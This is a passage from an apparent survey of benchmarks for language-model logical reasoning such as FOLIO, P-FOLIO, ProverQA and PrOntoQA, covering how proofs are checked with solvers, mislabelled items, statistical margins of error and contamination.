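Suppose a model ignores the premises and answers True or False according to whether the statement to judge is true in real life. If we group the items by whether that statement is true in real life, and the labels are balanced within each group, the model gets half of each group right and its bias doesn't show. If we group them by whether the statement the argument proves is true in real life, the model gets everything right in one group and everything wrong in the other, because a False item asks about the negation of what the argument proves. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by comparing accuracy on items where the label matches the facts with accuracy on items where it doesn't.

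## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

With three labels, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model worked the item out. If a model is equally likely to solve an item or guess, a correct answer still leaves a 25% chance that it guessed. A model that solves 40% of the items and guesses the rest will score about 60%, so about a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

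A proof is much harder to get right by luck than an answer, because every step has to follow. Several groups have therefore asked models for their reasoning and checked it too, first against human-written proofs and later with solvers.

### Proofs written by people

*P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) added proofs to FOLIO's stories, written by six students with training in first-order logic. For each step, the annotator recorded the one or two premises or earlier steps it used, the new statement in English, and the inference rule. If a step needed a rule that wasn't on the standard list, the annotator first had to verify the rule with a truth table calculator, because early in the project some annotators had used rules that seemed right but weren't.

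The proofs have between 0 and 20 steps, and 26% have more than five. A proof of up to five steps took about five minutes to write, and a longer one took about an hour. Each item has only one proof, although in a pilot study different annotators sometimes proved the same conclusion differently.

One story has these premises:

1. No mansion houses are in urban areas.
2. All skyscrapers are in urban areas.
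3. Every creepy haunted house is a mansion house.
4. Any building that is terrifying on Halloween is a creepy haunted house.
5. The LaLaurie House is terrifying on Halloween, or it is a creepy haunted house.

The conclusion is that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, it is not a mansion house. By premises 4 and 5, it is a creepy haunted house either way. It is therefore a mansion house, so it is not in an urban area and not a skyscraper. The if-part is true and the then-part is false, so the conclusion is False.

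The annotator's proof of this runs to step 14. One reason is that the protocol forbids proof by cases, so the annotator has to replace "either way" with "the LaLaurie House is a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house" and then add a step to remove the repetition. The length of a human proof therefore overstates how many steps some items need.

The proof also has three wrong citations. Step 11 cites a step 10 that doesn't exist. Step 6 should cite the fact that creepy haunted houses aren't skyscrapers, and step 7 should cite the fact that terrifying Halloween buildings aren't, but the two citations are swapped. Every statement in the proof still follows from the premises.

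Yu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 version from early 2024. It scored 60.2% when it gave only the answer and 65.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first. They read all the proofs and found that 10.7% of its correct answers came with incorrect reasoning, where GPT-4 either lost track of a long chain of inferences or used common sense as a shortcut. Its score falls to 58.2% if we count only items with both a correct answer and a correct proof.

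These figures also show that GPT-4 wasn't guessing blindly on the other 41.8% of the items. A blind guesser would have labeled a third of them correctly, but GPT-4 labeled only about a sixth correctly. Its failed proofs tended to lead it to a wrong label. The simple calculation above assumes blind guessing, so it would have overestimated the number of lucky answers.

GPT-4 answered most items correctly when the human proof had one to five steps, about half when it had six to ten, and none when it had 16 or more. Yu and colleagues gave it single steps from the human proofs and asked whether each step's conclusion was true. When it wrote an explanation before answering, it scored 87% on steps with common inference rules and 80% on steps with unusual ones. But the correct answer was always True, so a model that always answered True would have scored 100%.

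### A correct answer that counted as an error

As an example of faulty reasoning, Yu and colleagues print an item about a traveller called Kate. In short, its premises are:

1. Nobody who has never left the United States has been to Europe.
2. Everyone who has travelled to the Iberian Peninsula has been to Europe.
3. Everyone who has visited Barcelona has travelled to the Iberian Peninsula.
4. Everyone who has taken a selfie at the Sagrada Familia basilica has visited Madrid.
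5. If Kate has either taken such a selfie or never left the United States, then it is not the case that she has either visited Barcelona or never left the United States.

The conclusion is that Kate has not taken a selfie there. The label is True, but GPT-4 answered Unknown, which is correct for the text as printed. If Kate has left the United States, visited Madrid, taken the selfie and never been to Barcelona, all five premises hold and the conclusion is false. If she has left the country but never took the selfie, the premises also hold and the conclusion is true.

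The label would be correct if premise 4 mentioned Barcelona, where the basilica really is. Taking the selfie would then mean that Kate has visited Barcelona, and so has been to Europe and has left the United States, which contradicts premise 5. A reader who knows where the basilica is will supply Barcelona without noticing.

GPT-4's reasoning was still poor. It misread premise 5, then answered Unknown because no premise directly states whether Kate took the selfie. Requiring a direct statement would rule out almost every deduction. Unknown was the correct answer, but the benchmark marked it wrong. Comparing answers with labels couldn't have detected the faulty reasoning or the wrong label.

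### How a program checks a proof

Reading proofs is slow, so newer methods use a language model to translate the reasoning into formulas and a solver to test them. The translation has to use the same symbols for the premises, the steps and the conclusion, or the solver can't connect them. The solver then tests each step the same way it tests a label.

When a solver checks a step, the result depends on what the solver may use. If it may use all the premises, it will accept a correct statement that the model reached by faulty reasoning. If it may use only what the step cites, it will also reject a step that omits a premise it needs. Neither method limits the size of a step. When the label is True, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a proof that reaches the conclusion in one step would pass. P-FOLIO's limit of two premises per step prevents most such leaps.

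*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) checks a whole argument at once. A language model turns the text into a short program for the Z3 solver, which determines whether the premises entail the conclusion, contradict it or do neither. The model may also add definitions and unstated common knowledge. The program reports an error if the stated premises contradict each other or the added knowledge. It also reports an error if the model has added the conclusion as a premise, though the model never did this.

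They compared this with asking the same models directly, and counted a program that failed to run as a wrong answer. All figures are percentages, and the FoVer columns include the added common knowledge:

| Test | GPT-4o, directly | GPT-4o, FoVer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, directly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, open-world version | 43.5 | 89.5 | 54.5 | 91.0 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
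| Models' reasoning on MuSiQue | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| Models' reasoning on StrategyQA | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |

In the last two rows, language models wrote the reasoning for general-knowledge questions, and people marked whether it was logically correct. FoVer helped where the text was concrete and hurt where it was vague, as in "longer than every number discovered in Pi". On StrategyQA, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's programs didn't run, but 82.6% of the ones that did were right.

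On FOLIO, the added common knowledge improved accuracy slightly, although the stories should contain everything the reader needs. Pei and colleagues traced the improvement to gaps like the one in the James story. In one item, FOLIO's formulas include the fact that Lily is a customer, but the English doesn't. Adding the missing fact recovers the intended label, but it would also hide a gap in a model's proof. A checker for this kind of benchmark should therefore report added facts separately.

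FoVer also exposed some wrong labels. With both models, it answered True to a FOLIO item labelled False. The item's conclusion is an "if" statement whose two halves are both false, which makes the statement true.

### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a system called MATP to test each step of a model's reasoning separately. They gave ten models 1,083 problems from FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProntoQA-OOD, all labelled True or False, and collected 10,830 answers. Five were general models, such as GPT-4o, and five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

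GPT-4o translates the premises and the model's steps, and a solver called Vampire marks each step as provable, refutable or neither. The program then collects the provable steps and checks whether these alone, without the original premises, are enough to settle the answer. This gives six categories:

| | Every step follows | Some step doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, steps are enough to prove it | T1 | T2 |
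| Right answer, steps are not enough to prove it | T3 | T4 |
| Wrong answer | F1 | F2 |

In one T3 case, GPT-3.5 had to judge whether Fiona is not big. It proved that Anne is big, which has nothing to do with Fiona, but its answer happened to match the label. In a T4 case, a small DeepSeek model invented the fact that Sally is a "gorpus" and built its proof on it.

The test for "enough" is lenient. A step that copies a premise counts as provable, so under the published procedure a model that copied out all the premises and then gave the right answer would get a T1. T1 therefore means that the model wrote nothing unsupported and left out nothing essential, but not that it spelled out the deduction.

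Reasoning models and general models had similar answer accuracy on the simpler data, but reasoning models produced valid proofs much more consistently. On ProntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek R1's responses were T1, whereas Llama 3.1 8B often gave correct answers without valid proofs. Every conclusion in ProntoQA-OOD is True, so answer accuracy there can't distinguish reasoning from a habit of answering True.

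Zheng, Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to judge the steps without a solver. Across the three data sets, GPT-4o scored between 45 and 49 out of 100, while MATP scored between 84 and 94. The two models often rejected correct steps that took several inferences and confused "refutable" with "neither".

MATP failed to process 31.9% of the responses to FOLIO's natural-English problems, against about 1% for each of the other two data sets. When the solver's result for the conclusion doesn't match the benchmark's label, GPT-4o redoes the translation, up to three attempts in all. The mismatch may come from a bad translation or a bad label, and the program can't distinguish the two. This procedure tends to exclude mislabelled items, but it may also keep a bad translation that matches a wrong label.

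Zheng, Li and colleagues didn't audit FOLIO systematically, but they found at least seven training items with wrong labels or similar annotation errors when they read some of the failures. In one, about tennis players, FOLIO's formula wrongly makes every professional with a high win ratio a member of the "Big 3", which may be why the label is wrong.

### Separating the skills

A model can fail a FOLIO item because it misreads a sentence or because it can't do the deduction, and the label alone doesn't tell us which. The nonsense-word comparison described earlier comes from a benchmark that Rabern and colleagues built to keep such skills apart. It has three tasks:

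- Translate a sentence into a formula.
- Pick the conclusion that follows from a set of premises out of six candidates.
- Construct a countermodel for an invalid argument.

A program generates every sentence together with its formula, in both plain English and nonsense words from Lewis Carroll. For example, "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it" has the same formula as a sentence about a human and a donkey chasing each other. Averaged over the models, accuracy at picking conclusions was 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense words, while translation accuracy was 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense words.

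In the third task, the argument might be "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath". A language model could answer with a counterexample containing two things, 0 and 1, where both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and Zindle is 1. Z3 then checks that the premises hold and the conclusion fails in that counterexample.

| Model | Picks the right conclusion | Constructs a countermodel |
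|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 13.3% |
| o3 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, also translated 95.3% of the sentences correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually tell which conclusion follows but could rarely show why another one doesn't. Unfamiliarity with the format may explain some of this, but most of the failed countermodels in the study were well formed and failed because they didn't make the premises true and the conclusion false.

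Countermodels make it possible to check the reasoning behind Unknown answers. These answers have no proof from the premises, which is why MATP leaves Unknown items out. A designer can instead ask the model for two situations that satisfy the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. In the example, the countermodel is one of these, and making Zindle 0 gives the other. A solver can check both, and a model that answered Unknown only because it found no proof would often be unable to supply them.

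Rabern and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on 100,000 translations and 100,000 countermodels. Its translation accuracy rose from 8.3% to 95.0% and its countermodel accuracy from 0% to about 23%, but it got no better at picking conclusions. It often wrote out derivations without choosing an option, and when it did choose, it was right about as often as before. Training a model in the parts of a logical check therefore doesn't guarantee that it will combine them.

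### Proofs in a minimal formal language

Another way to avoid translation errors is to have the model write its proof in a formal language from the start. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) does this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. Most use a language for step-by-step proofs that is small enough to explain in a short prompt. Models write proofs, find errors in proofs, and restore missing parts. A program checks the result, ignores small slips of notation, and reports the first real mistake.

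ProofGrid's tasks separate models that score similarly when only the answers are checked. On a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, DeepSeek 3.1 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%, respectively.

ProofGrid achieves this precision by greatly limiting what it tests. It covers propositional and equational logic without quantifiers, and it contains no natural English. A model's score is therefore little evidence of whether it could work out what a FOLIO premise means. The score also depends partly on how well the model learns an unfamiliar notation, which the tolerant checker only partly corrects for.

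### When there are several valid proofs

A model's proof can be valid without resembling the reference. The four-step argument about the LaLaurie House has little in common with the annotator's 14 steps. Yu and colleagues partly allow for this by sampling several proofs from a model and having GPT-4 judge whether any of them follows a similar path to the human one. By this measure, GPT-4 produced a similar proof for 55.3% of the items with one sample and 66.9% with 20. But a valid proof that takes a different path still counts as a failure.

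*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by checking proofs without comparing them to a reference. Each of its 900 program-generated items has 2 to 19 known solutions. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, her fingerprint or a security escort. A solution is a set of premises that entails the conclusion but no longer does if we remove any one of them, so two proofs that use the same premises in a different order count as one solution.

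A language model translates each proposed proof into first-order logic, and Prover9 checks whether each step follows from what it cites and whether the cited premises entail the conclusion. These verdicts matched those of human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Language models that judged the proofs with access to the reference solutions matched the experts on at most 87.2% of steps and 83.9% of proofs.

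Three of the models they tested come both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length first:

| Model | At least one valid proof, without → with thinking | Share of known solutions found, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% → 91.2% | 8.2% → 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% → 88.0% | 16.5% → 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% → 61.7% | 12.9% → 15.7% |

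Thinking helped every pair, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, giving a valid proof for 96.1% of the items and finding 59.6% of the known solutions. Finding every solution is harder than the task in FOLIO, where a model can label a conclusion correctly without doing so.

Most errors came from faulty deduction and few from misreading the text. When models couldn't connect the premises to the conclusion, they tended to invent an intermediate statement that did. The task encourages this because every conclusion is provable and given to the model. A True, False or Unknown format at least doesn't reveal whether the conclusion can be proved or disproved.

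### Mistakes in the reference and the translation

Human proofs can be wrong too. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) used a solver to check whether each step in P-FOLIO's proofs follows from only the statements it cites. They could check 386 items labeled True or False, because for many others FOLIO's formulas didn't parse or didn't support the label. Every step passed in only 202 of the 386 proofs (52.3%).

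Most of the failures were about citations. Of the 1,305 steps that the solver could test, 230 didn't follow from what they cited, but 191 of those did follow from the story's full set of premises. In one, an annotator concluded that some German politician sat in two parliaments, and cited the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's memberships but not the one that makes him a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand:

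| Source of the failure | Steps |
|---|---|
| The annotator's reasoning | 21 |
| The translation of the step | 11 |
| FOLIO's own formula for a premise | 7 |

One of the 21 reasoning errors starts from the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator inferred that it is neither. This is a mistake even though the song is obviously not from the 12th century, because the premise rules out only the combination.

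About 1.6% of the tested steps contain a human reasoning error. A benchmark that compared a model's steps with these proofs would often penalise the model for citing the right premises.

Translation can also make a bad step look good, because a language model may silently correct a mistake as it translates. Ansari and Liza told their translator to write exactly what each step states, even if it is wrong, and to leave the formula blank if the story's symbols can't express it. They checked the translations of 50 steps that had passed and found 46 faithful. One of the other four mixed up a property and an individual, which could let a bad step pass. With a sample of 50, the true share of faithful translations could be between about 81% and 97%.

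The reliability of translation depends heavily on the text. LogicGraph's items started as formulas, and its translator is given examples that pair formulas with their wording, which probably explains part of its high agreement with experts. FOLIO's sentences started as English, and MATP lost almost a third of the responses to them. Agreement measured on generated text is therefore a poor guide to how well the same method will work on stories written by people.

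### Whether the model used its own reasoning

A model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one MATP case, GPT-4o correctly proved that Bob is white and then gave the wrong final answer. A model can also choose an answer from a cue and then write a valid proof of it, and the proof won't reveal that it did so. Rabern and colleagues similarly note that their own tasks measure a model's behaviour but don't establish how the model arrives at it.

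Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a related inconsistency. Models often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. They could recognise the errors but didn't apply that ability while writing the proofs.

A valid proof is good evidence that a model can carry out the deduction, even if the model reached its answer some other way. To test whether the answer depends on the proof, a designer can delete a premise that the proof cites and ask again. If a solver confirms that the label is now Unknown and the model still answers True, its first answer probably didn't depend on the proof it gave.

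## Reading the scores: what FOLIO and its successors have shown

Most papers compare models by accuracy, the share of labels a model gets right, and don't check the reasoning behind the answers. Han and colleagues published the first accuracies for FOLIO, which are now history, and also tested people. These are their results on the 226 test conclusions:

| Who or what answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
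| Always answering True | 38.5 |
| BERT-base, trained on FOLIO | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on FOLIO | 62.1 |
| Flan-T5-Large, trained on FOLIO | 65.9 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 61.3 |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 with a solver (LINC) | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 with a solver (Logic-LM) | 78.1 |
| People without training in logic | 61.8 |
| People with training in logic | 96.0 |

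The three trained models are small and learned from FOLIO's 1,001 training items. GPT-4 had at most eight examples in its prompt, and its score of 64.2% is an average over five random choices of examples. Logic-LM and LINC both have GPT-4 translate the story for a solver, and they raised the score by 9 to 14 points.

The people without training were high-school and community-college students, who did about as well as GPT-4. Han and colleagues conclude that FOLIO requires a good knowledge of first-order logic, but some of that knowledge is about conventions. For example, a reader who understands the story but doesn't know the open-world assumption will probably answer False to the item about Beijing being in southern China. The 34-point gap between the two groups therefore reflects both skill at deduction and familiarity with the rules of the task.

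### Why GPT-4 did worse on HybLogic

GPT-4's 64.2% is an average of two very different results. Han and colleagues scored WikiLogic and the template-based HybLogic separately:

| Method | WikiLogic (%) | HybLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on FOLIO | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5, answering directly | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| GPT-3.5 translates, a program deduces | 45.2 | 61.8 |
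| GPT-4 translates, a program deduces | 59.1 | 67.9 |

These figures average out to the overall scores only if each part supplies about half of the test set, or roughly 113 conclusions. GPT-4's 22-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. RoBERTa-large's 2.8-point advantage on HybLogic amounts to about three conclusions and could easily be chance. An explanation of these results has to cover both GPT-4's large drop and the lack of any drop for RoBERTa-large.

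The best-supported explanation for GPT-4's drop is that HybLogic's arguments are longer, since GPT-4 did much worse on deep conclusions in general. The last row of the table also supports this. GPT-4's HybLogic score rose 15 points, to 67.9%, when it only translated the sentences and an inference engine worked out the label. GPT-4 could evidently translate many of these stories correctly even when it couldn't carry out the deduction.

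GPT-4's score on WikiLogic fell by 16 points when an inference engine did the deduction. Han and colleagues point out that WikiLogic's sentences are more varied, which makes them harder to translate into first-order logic. Missing premises may also contribute, since a model that answers directly can fill the gaps and an inference engine can't. Some of the 75.4% that GPT-4 scored by answering directly may therefore come from sharing the annotators' assumptions.

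Han and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 had seen texts like the WikiLogic stories before. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by rewriting the same arguments to be about invented people and places. The tests without premises covered FOLIO as a whole, so their result of about 40% could be an average of, say, 47% on one part and 33% on the other.

Han and colleagues think RoBERTa-large learned some of the templates' patterns in training. They kept each story entirely in either the training or the test data, but a template can produce several stories, so the same pattern could appear in both. Retraining the model with some templates held out completely would test this. If its HybLogic score then fell to about the level of always answering True, most of its earlier lead over that baseline came from the patterns.

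### What GPT-4 got wrong

Han and colleagues also read GPT-4's wrong answers and sorted them by cause:

- In about 65%, GPT-4 couldn't build a correct chain of reasoning for a complex problem.
- In 25%, it made a faulty inference in some step.
- In 5%, it struggled with a complicated sentence.
- In 5%, it took a common-sense shortcut that led to the wrong label.

The first two causes are hard to tell apart, since one faulty step is enough to break a chain. GPT-4 got about 81 of the 226 conclusions wrong, so if Han and colleagues read all of them, the 5% for shortcuts is only about four answers. With so few cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

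The four causes do not include wrong labels. If the test set has the same rate of wrong labels as the auditors found in the validation set (8.4%), about 19 test conclusions are mislabelled, and a model that reasons correctly would be marked wrong on each. Some of GPT-4's "errors" may therefore be correct answers, like its answer to the item about Kate and the basilica.

### The margin of error

A test set is a sample, so a model would score somewhat differently on another set of similar items. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.642 and *n* = 226, the margin is about six points, so GPT-4's score is compatible with a true accuracy from 58% to 70%. The scores of RoBERTa-large, Flan-T5-Large and GPT-4 with eight examples are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

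The true margin is larger because FOLIO's conclusions aren't independent. The test set has only around 77 stories, with about three conclusions each, and a model that misreads one premise may get all three wrong. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of conclusions per story and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on conclusions from the same story. *r* is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of a story's conclusions right or all of them wrong. An *r* of 0.2 widens the margin from six points to about seven, and an *r* of 0.5 to almost nine.

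Averaging over five sets of examples, as Han and colleagues did, reduces the noise from the choice of prompt, but not from the choice of stories. A better way to compare two models is to run both on the same items and count how many each gets right that the other gets wrong. If the counts are 30 and 10, the difference is probably real even if the margins of error around their scores overlap.

### Newer models on FOLIO

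Scores on FOLIO have risen a lot since GPT-4. Qi and colleagues tested several 2024 models on FOLIO for comparison with ProverQA, and Chen and colleagues did the same for JustLogic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reported results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 when they had to write their reasoning in a formal language that a computer can check.

| Source | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 72.1 |
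| Qi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 |
| Qi and colleagues | Mistral Large | 83.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 86.2 |
| *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* | GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 | 85–87 |

These figures come from different prompts and probably different questions. GPT-4o's two scores are four points apart, and it scored only 67.9% when Qi and colleagues asked for an answer without reasoning. Their FOLIO accuracies are all multiples of 1/140, so they seem to have used 140 questions, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. The order of the models in the table is therefore uncertain.

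*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* used 203 items, the size of FOLIO's validation set. A perfect reasoner would score 91.6% on that set's original labels. With so few items, a score of 86% has a margin of error of nearly five points, so GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may be very close to the ceiling or several points below it.

A model can score above 91.6% on the uncorrected FOLIO validation set only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels, either because it makes the same unstated assumptions as the annotators or because it has memorised the answers. A score of 95% would therefore be no better evidence of deduction than 91%.

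Models can also lose points by being strict. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 answered True or False, they were right 94–98% of the time across FOLIO and a second benchmark, which means many of their errors came from answering Unknown too often. We would expect this when models have to prove their answers formally and a story lacks a premise like "James is an employee".

Detecting small differences between strong models takes far more items than FOLIO has. For example, distinguishing a true accuracy of 86% from one of 89% with separate samples would take about 930 items per model, roughly four times FOLIO's test set. Comparing models on the same items reduces this number, but wrong labels would still favour a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

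### ProverQA

When Qi and colleagues introduced ProverQA in early 2025, its hard subset looked like a serious challenge. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 94.2% on the easy items, 79.4% on the medium ones and 50.0% on the hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the hard subset, with 56.4%. Each subset has 500 items, so the margin of error on the hard scores is about four points.

To find out what made the items hard, Qi and colleagues removed the distractors, which raised GPT-4o's score on the hard subset to 57.4%. When they also put the premises in the order the proof uses them, the score rose to 62.4%. About 12 of the 50 points GPT-4o originally lost were therefore due to having to find and order the relevant premises. The rest were due to longer proofs and harder inference patterns, and probably to mislabelled items like the one about Buster the dog.

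Asking seven models to reason step by step raised their average score by 12.9 points on the easy subset but only 3.9 on the hard one. None of the seven was a reasoning model. The 50% figure therefore describes the models of 2024, and we shouldn't assume the hard subset would still be hard for newer ones.

### JustLogic and the comparison with people

Scores on JustLogic have risen from 65.6% for GPT-4o to 88.8% for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 1,050 test items, DeepSeek R1 on 350, and OpenAI's o1 on only 70 because of limited access. The 95% interval is therefore much wider for o1 (61.5% to 81.9%) than for GPT-5.5 (86.7% to 90.5%).

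The ranking also depends on which items are scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.0% and DeepSeek R1 80.9% overall, but DeepSeek R1 was ahead on the 70 items that every model answered. Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models on all the items both had answered, and found statistically significant differences for 35 of the 55 pairs. When they used only the 70 common items, they found such differences for 15 pairs.

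People averaged 73.0% in the same study, with an interval from 64.7% to 80.0%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 all scored higher, but on the 42 items that people answered, only DeepSeek R1's lead was statistically significant. Four of the 18 participants got all seven of their questions right, but they weren't necessarily perfect reasoners. Someone with a 73% chance of getting each question right would get all seven about 11% of the time, so we would expect two perfect scores among 18 such people.

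Chen and colleagues discuss whether JustLogic is nearing saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for the benchmark to rank them. They expect models to reach 100% eventually, as calculators do on arithmetic, and they see the rise as real progress. They may be right, but a benchmark can also saturate without models reasoning well, since a rule that does no reasoning scores 79.6% on JustLogic.

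One proposed remedy is to generate larger proofs. At proof sizes of 8 to 11, GPT-4o scored 53.0% and DeepSeek R1 65.0%, only three to four points below their scores at sizes 6 and 7. Larger proofs also don't remove the repetition of the conclusion in the premises, so a designer should fix that cue before making the items harder.

### QMFOLBench

QMFOLBench, the benchmark with separate settings for depth, width and distractors, came out in 2026 with depths of up to 20. The strongest models had almost solved it on arrival. Zheng and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

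| Model | All items | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

With 2,880 items, even small differences between the top models are measurable. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 28 mistakes and GPT-5.4 about 75. On a test set of FOLIO's size, the same error rates would give about two mistakes and six, a difference that could easily be chance. Both models' performance also stayed stable at the greatest depth and width, so Zheng and colleagues would have to go well beyond 20 to find the models' limits.

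The scores for each label are more informative than the averages. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got only 11.9% of the False items right and answered Unknown to 87.7% of them. One False conclusion is that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. The premises together imply that an animal with webbed feet and no stripes can't build nests, but no single premise states this. A model that checks only for a direct proof or a direct contradiction finds neither and answers Unknown. GPT-5.4 answered Unknown to this item even with high reasoning effort.

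In the printed examples, False conclusions begin with "there exists", so a model that relied on the opening words, one of the cues described earlier, would get most False items right. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got most of them wrong, so it wasn't using that cue.

Models with similar accuracy can still differ in how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they use. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort averaged 2,732 tokens per item, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 12,468 and did slightly better. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, averaged 14,990. Designers whose benchmarks are close to saturation can report token counts as well, although longer answers don't always mean that the items are harder.

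### PrOntoQA over eighteen months

In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on PrOntoQA, one of the benchmarks that Han and colleagues criticised for needing only one rule of inference. They generated 300 True-or-False problems that take one to three steps and contain distractors and statements that conflict with reality, such as "Each sheep is a feline". Random guessing would score 50%.

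They tried up to six prompts with each model. Some simply asked the question, while others explained a strategy, such as working forwards from the facts or backwards from the question. The table compares the plain question with each model's best prompt:

| Period | Model | Plain question (%) | Best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-3 | 47.0 | 69.0 |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 83.0 | 98.7 |
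| September 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 73.3 | 98.3 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| June 2025 | o3 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 100.0 |

McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the improvement from 2023 to 2024 to models that reason step by step without being prompted to. GPT-4 usually replied to the plain question with a bare "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute the 2025 gains to the reasoning models.

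Progress looks much smaller in the last column. GPT-4 already scored 98.7% in December 2023 with a prompt that taught it to work backwards, so PrOntoQA had little room left to measure improvement in the strongest models. Scores on the plain question mostly reflected whether a model reasoned before answering. Anyone comparing scores from different years should therefore check that the prompts gave each model a fair chance to reason.

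### Leaked items and new items

A high score can also mean that a model has seen the answers. FOLIO is especially vulnerable to such leaks because many researchers report scores on its public validation set, and papers about FOLIO print test items. Qi and colleagues cite leaks as a reason to generate benchmarks automatically, since people can't update handwritten ones often.

Renaming the names and categories in a benchmark is a simple check for memorised items. McGinness and Baumgartner replaced all of them in PrOntoQA's generator, for example "animal" with "angel", and ran some of the models again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 99.3% and 100% on the new problems, at least as well as before. Falcon3 10B, a small model that translated the problems for a solver, fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, which suggests it was partly relying on familiar words.

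The check shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't need the old names, but not whether it had been trained on the same kind of problem, because the new problems keep PrOntoQA's sentence patterns and chains of rules.

Generating a fresh test set has the same limitation. It makes memorised answers useless, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help if a developer has trained a model on the public generator.

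In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 769 ProverQA problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. They removed all the Unknown items, so random guessing would score 50%, and gave the model the premises as numbered formulas. On hard items that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%.

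A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged whether the reasoning was valid. Only 22.0% of the answers had both the right label and valid reasoning, while about 69% had the right label but reasoning that the judge rejected. On 128 newly generated problems with stories by a different model, accuracy was still 87.0%, but only 11.9% of the answers had both the right label and valid reasoning. Measuring accuracy on new items from the same generator therefore didn't reveal the invalid reasoning.

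The judge may have been too strict, but the study includes a useful comparison. When Chen, Zhou and Zhang gave the full reward only if a solver could verify every step, accuracy on the hard items was almost the same, at 93.0%, but the share of answers that were both correct and sound rose to 76.1%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

### Whether the training transfers

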